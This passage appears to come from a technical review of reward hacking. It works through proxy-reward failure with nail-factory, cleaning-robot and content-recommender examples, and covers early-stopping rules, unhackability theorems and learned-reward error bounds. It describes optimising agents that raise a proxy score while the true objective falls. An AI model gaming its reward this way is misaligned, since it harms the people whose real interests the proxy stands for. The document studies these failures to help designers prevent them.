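| Start | 0.5 | 0.5 | 300 | 200 |
| Mending reaches its limit | 1 | 0.6 | 560 | 440 |
| End | 1 | 1 | 600 | 400 |

At first, training raises x five times as fast as y, so the extra mending outweighs the extra cutting. When x reaches 1, the path hits the edge of the square and turns. From then on, the agent can raise V only by cutting up more nails, so the true score falls.

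In general, if the angle is less than 90° and training starts inside the polytope, the true score rises along the first straight stretch of the path. Each time the path meets a new face, it turns, and the true score may start to fall. Each turn also takes the path further from the proxy's direction, so the proxy gains less per unit of distance and the true score is more likely to fall late in training.

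### When to stop

Suppose the designers know only that the angle between the directions of the proxy and the true objective is at most θ. If the path makes an angle φ with the proxy's direction, it can make an angle of up to φ + θ with the true objective's. The true score can fall only if φ + θ is more than 90°, or equivalently if cos φ < sin θ. Designers can calculate cos φ, because it is the proxy's gain per unit of distance divided by the largest possible gain per unit of distance.

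Karwowski and colleagues therefore stop training at the first step where

(gain in V) / (distance moved) < sin θ × (fastest possible gain in V per unit of distance).

They state this inequality correctly in their theorem but reverse it in their pseudocode. They prove that if the proxy's gain per unit of distance keeps falling during training, the rule picks the policy with the best worst-case true score among those on the training path.

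In the factory, the fastest possible gain is √(500² + 100²) ≈ 510. Along the edge of the square, the gain is 100, or 0.196 of the maximum. This is below the threshold of sin 22.6° ≈ 0.385, so the rule stops training at the edge, where U peaks at 440. If the designers had wrongly believed that the angle was at most 10°, the threshold would have been 0.174, and training would have continued until U fell to 400.

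The rule can also stop too soon. Suppose the afternoon's work really adds 50 nails instead of destroying 100. The true angle is then only 5.6°, but designers who allow for 22.6° still stop at the edge, with U at 530 instead of 550.

Designers therefore need a reliable upper limit on θ. If their limit is too low, the agent can do as much harm as one trained without the rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from the amount of data behind a learned proxy, or from expert judgements of the true reward. The rule also requires visit counts. Designers can estimate these by running the policy, but this may take substantial resources and give noisy results.

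The experiments used small artificial environments, such as grids, trees and randomly generated worlds. In each, the researchers drew two random reward functions, treated one as the true reward, and mixed the two in different proportions to make ten proxies. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of the 30,400 cases. Designers don't choose proxies at random, so this figure doesn't indicate how often real proxies fail.

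Stopping early prevented the fall every time, but it sacrificed a lot of true reward.

| Environment | Average true reward lost by stopping early |
|---|---|
| Randomly generated worlds | 10% |
| Trees | 20–21% |
| Grids | 29–31% |
| Grids with a penalty-free path | 41% |
| Grids with a cliff | 44% |

In four cases out of five, there was no fall to prevent, so the rule could only reduce reward. Losses were smaller when the angle was small. In the randomly generated worlds, the median loss was about 0.1 per cent, so a minority of bad cases accounted for most of the average loss. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the rule mainly where avoiding a fall is essential.

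### Proxies that never reverse a preference

A stricter requirement is that improving the proxy score should never lower the true one. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy hackable on a set of policies if the set contains two policies, π and π′, with

V(π) > V(π′) but U(π) < U(π′).

If there is no such pair, the proxy is unhackable. Maximising an unhackable proxy gives a policy at least as good as every policy with a lower proxy score. So if the default has a lower proxy score than π*, the strong claim of Goodhart's law is false.

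"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the robot cleans each room fully or not at all, a proxy that gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is unhackable, because it never scores a worse result above a better one. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it scores a clean attic, worth 1 to the owner, above a clean bedroom and kitchen, worth 2.

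Getting the details wrong can also be harmless or harmful. If the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives 1 for each is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the same proxy is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic and bedroom higher than cleaning the kitchen alone, even though the attic and bedroom together are worth only 2.5.

Even the good proxies fail once the robot can act at random. One example is the proxy that ignores the kitchen. A robot that cleans the attic half the time and otherwise cleans nothing scores 0.5 on both this proxy and the true objective. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true objective. The first robot therefore scores higher on the proxy even though the owner would prefer the second.

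Skalse and colleagues prove that when the agent may choose its actions with any probabilities, a proxy and a true objective are unhackable in only two cases. Either they rank all policies identically, or at least one of them gives every policy the same score.

This follows from the geometry of visit counts. If the proxy and the true objective point in different directions, there is a direction in which V rises and U falls. A small step in that direction from any policy inside the polytope gives a new policy that V ranks above the original and U ranks below it. In the factory, slightly raising the chance of cutting up nails is such a step.

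The same step works in any set of policies that has some volume, however small. Skalse and colleagues point out that this includes the policies whose proxy scores are within some small distance of the maximum. A floor on the proxy therefore can't make a hackable proxy unhackable unless it excludes almost every policy. The argument also applies to caps and bands, since the policies they allow also form a set with volume.

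This result is weaker than it may appear. A proxy that is within ε of the true objective everywhere is nearly always hackable, yet maximising it loses at most 2ε of true value. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict, because it treats both directions of disagreement alike. For example, a dishwashing robot's proxy might give a low score to a policy that solves climate change. That makes the proxy hackable, even though nobody expects the robot to discover such a policy while learning to wash dishes.

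### A finite set of policies

With finitely many policies, other unhackable proxies exist. Suppose there are only three, A, B and C.

| Policy | U | V |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0 |

The proxy gives B and C the same value, so it differs from the true objective, but it never reverses the true objective's ranking of any two of the three policies. It becomes hackable if the agent may also randomize, following A with probability 0.4 and C otherwise. This mixture has V = 0.4 and U = 1.8, so the proxy ranks it above B, although B is better.

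Skalse and colleagues prove that a finite set of policies always has some proxy like this. Their proof gradually turns the true objective into its opposite, which eventually reverses every strict preference between two policies. Before a preference reverses, the two policies must tie. At the first tie, no preference has reversed yet, so the reward function at that point is unhackable.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) fills a gap in this proof by requiring that the policies' visit counts not all lie on one line. If B were an even mixture of A and C, its proxy score would always be halfway between theirs, and B could tie with C only if all three tied. The only possible proxies would then be the original ranking, its reverse and a trivial one.

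The theorem gives designers little practical help. It guarantees that some unhackable proxy exists, but not that theirs is one, and finding one by the proof's method requires knowing the true objective. The six policies in the nail factory's first table also form a finite set, yet V is hackable on them because it ranks rods above nails.

The unhackable proxies may also be barely simpler than the true objective. Skalse and colleagues studied a small environment with two situations, two actions and four deterministic policies. Of the 24 ways to order the policies, 12 corresponded to some reward function. In each of these 12 orderings, the researchers could make exactly two policies tie, but making a third tie with them made all four tie.

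### When the agent's model of the world is wrong

An agent can have the right objective and still rank policies wrongly because it mispredicts what they will do. In this case, V is the score the agent expects, and U is the score it would actually get. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves the same kind of impossibility here. If the set of policies has volume, an imperfect model reverses some preference unless it ranks every policy correctly or one of the scores is trivial.

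Limiting the agent to a finite set of policies helps less when the error is in the world model than when it is in the reward function. In one example with three policies, every possible world model gives the same ranking, so no model that differs from reality is safe in a nontrivial way.

The paper therefore also studies a version with a tolerance, ε, which counts a reversal only if one policy scores more than ε higher in the model and the other scores more than ε higher in reality. If the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, limiting the model's error at each step guarantees that no such reversal occurs, provided the agent doesn't plan too far ahead.

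For ε = 1, the planning horizon can be at most 1 + 1/√δ steps, where δ is the largest error in the probability that the model gives to any event at a single step. An agent that plans about 10 steps ahead needs δ to be at most 1.2 per cent, and one that plans 100 steps ahead needs about 0.01 per cent or less. The proof uses a uniform error bound, much like the one at the start, to limit how far the model can misjudge any policy's total score. When two policies are compared, two misjudgements of that size can't produce a larger reversal than allowed.

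### Leaving out something people value

Designers often know what kind of mistake their proxy contains even if they don't know its size. One common mistake is to leave out something that people care about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) identifies conditions under which any such omission eventually does harm.

In this model, the world has several attributes that people value, and all of them draw on limited resources. The proxy includes only some of these attributes. The agent raises the proxy score for as long as it can, which drains resources from the attributes the proxy omits.

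They illustrate this with a system that recommends content. People value advertising revenue (A), the quality of engagement (B), the diversity of content (C) and the well-being of the community (D). The true score is U = A + B + C + D, and the limit on resources is A² + B² + C² + D² ≤ 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are costly to measure, and well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy, so V = A + B. The table follows one possible path from an invented starting point, with no attribute allowed below zero.

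| A and B, each | C and D, each | V | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The first gains in revenue and engagement reduce diversity and well-being only slightly. The last 0.14 points gained on the proxy lower the true score by almost 2 points. A cap at V = 10 would stop the agent at the best point on this path. But it would also allow the agent to reach A = B = 5 while C and D fall to zero, which gives a true score of only 10.

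The general theorem covers attributes that can fall much further. It says that every incomplete proxy eventually drives the true score below any level u, however low, if two conditions hold:

- No attribute can rise or fall without limit while the world remains both feasible and acceptable, where "acceptable" means that U is at least u. This must be true for every u.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

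The first condition is also necessary. If it fails, an agent can pursue at least one incomplete proxy to the limit without this guaranteed loss.

Diminishing returns are one way to satisfy the first condition. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the true value gained from a small increase in it, divided by the resources the increase uses. The condition holds if each sensitivity never rises as its attribute grows and approaches zero, total true value and total resource use are each sums over the attributes, and every extra unit of an attribute uses at least some fixed amount of resources.

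The earlier case of U = x + 2y, with x + y at most 20, has no diminishing returns. People who used x as their proxy ended up worse off. If they had used y, the agent would have put the whole pool into y and raised U from 22 to 40. Leaving out x would have done no harm because a unit of y is always worth more than a unit of x.

### Holding the omitted attributes fixed

Restricting the agent's policies can remove the problem completely. If every allowed policy leaves the attributes missing from the proxy unchanged, and the proxy values the other attributes correctly, then any gain on the proxy is an equal gain in the true score. Unlike a floor or a cap, this restriction excludes the policies for which the proxy mismeasures changes in the true score.

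The restriction is hard to apply because designers would have to protect attributes they may not have thought of. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell mention research that instead limits the agent's overall effect on the world, but they expect this to remain difficult. The restriction can also leave the agent with nothing to do. At the start of the example, C and D use 98 of the 100 units of resources, and A and B already make the best use of the other 2.

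Updating the proxy solves that problem. If people ask for more A + C while the agent holds B and D fixed, the agent will move to A = C = 5, raising U from 16 to 18. If they then ask for more B + D, U reaches its maximum of 20. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that repeatedly pairing the most sensitive attribute with the least sensitive one leads to the best possible state, if returns diminish in a suitably regular way. People must know which attributes those are and still be able to change the agent's objective.

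Without the restriction, updating the proxy requires another assumption. An agent might destroy a huge amount of well-being for a tiny gain in revenue before anyone can react. If designers can't rule this out, the plan with the best worst case is to switch the agent off immediately. If the agent never wastes resources, designers can guarantee an improvement by putting the most sensitive attributes in the proxy and updating it before the agent has changed the world much.

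### Training error and the optimised policy

Designers who learn a proxy from data usually know its average error on those data, but all the guarantees above require much more than this. The nail factory's foreman orders rods on only one day in 1,000, so the proxy's average error on his behaviour is 10 pieces a day, or less than 1 per cent of its average score. An agent that maximises the proxy still produces 1,500 fewer nails than the best of the foreman's plans.

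A small enough average error would limit the loss from maximising the proxy. Suppose the average size of the error in the data is ε, and every available policy makes up at least a share p of the data. Then the sizes of any two policies' errors add up to at most ε/p, since otherwise those two alone would push the average above ε. Maximising the proxy loses at most the combined errors of π* and the best policy, so the loss is at most ε/p.

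For the foreman, the bound on the loss is 10/0.001 = 10,000 nails, which is too large to be useful. To guarantee a loss of at most 500 nails, the designers would need an average error of 0.5. If his rarest plan occurred one day in a million, they would need an average error of 0.0005. So no single standard of accuracy is enough for every set of data. The problem is far worse for language models, which can produce texts that are extremely unlikely in ordinary use.

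*How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that designers should judge a learned reward by the true reward of the policy it produces, not by how well it predicts scores on the original data. Optimising the reward changes the policy, which changes the inputs on which the reward must be accurate. The paper's bounds on the resulting loss distinguish between errors in learning and a mismatch in how strongly the policy favours high scores.

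Designers also need to know which change in the inputs caused a failure. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) distinguishes a change in users' prompts from a change in the policy that answers them, because the two need different remedies. A wider sample of prompts can help with a change in prompts, but it doesn't show how the reward scores the unusual answers that only an optimised policy gives.

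One remedy for the second is to collect feedback on those answers. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) analyses a method that compares a reference policy's behaviour with that of the policy trained on the current proxy. Under certain conditions, including a reward that is linear in known features, the analysis bounds the total loss while the designers repair the proxy. It assumes that training finds the best policy for each repaired proxy, which the paper acknowledges may not happen in practice.

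Better coverage isn't enough if the learner misinterprets the feedback. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, the training comparisons connect every state, and the learned reward fits them as well as any reward can. But the learner treats a state's prospects for later reward as reward in itself. A policy that maximises the learned reward earns an average true reward of −1, although the best policy's average is positive.
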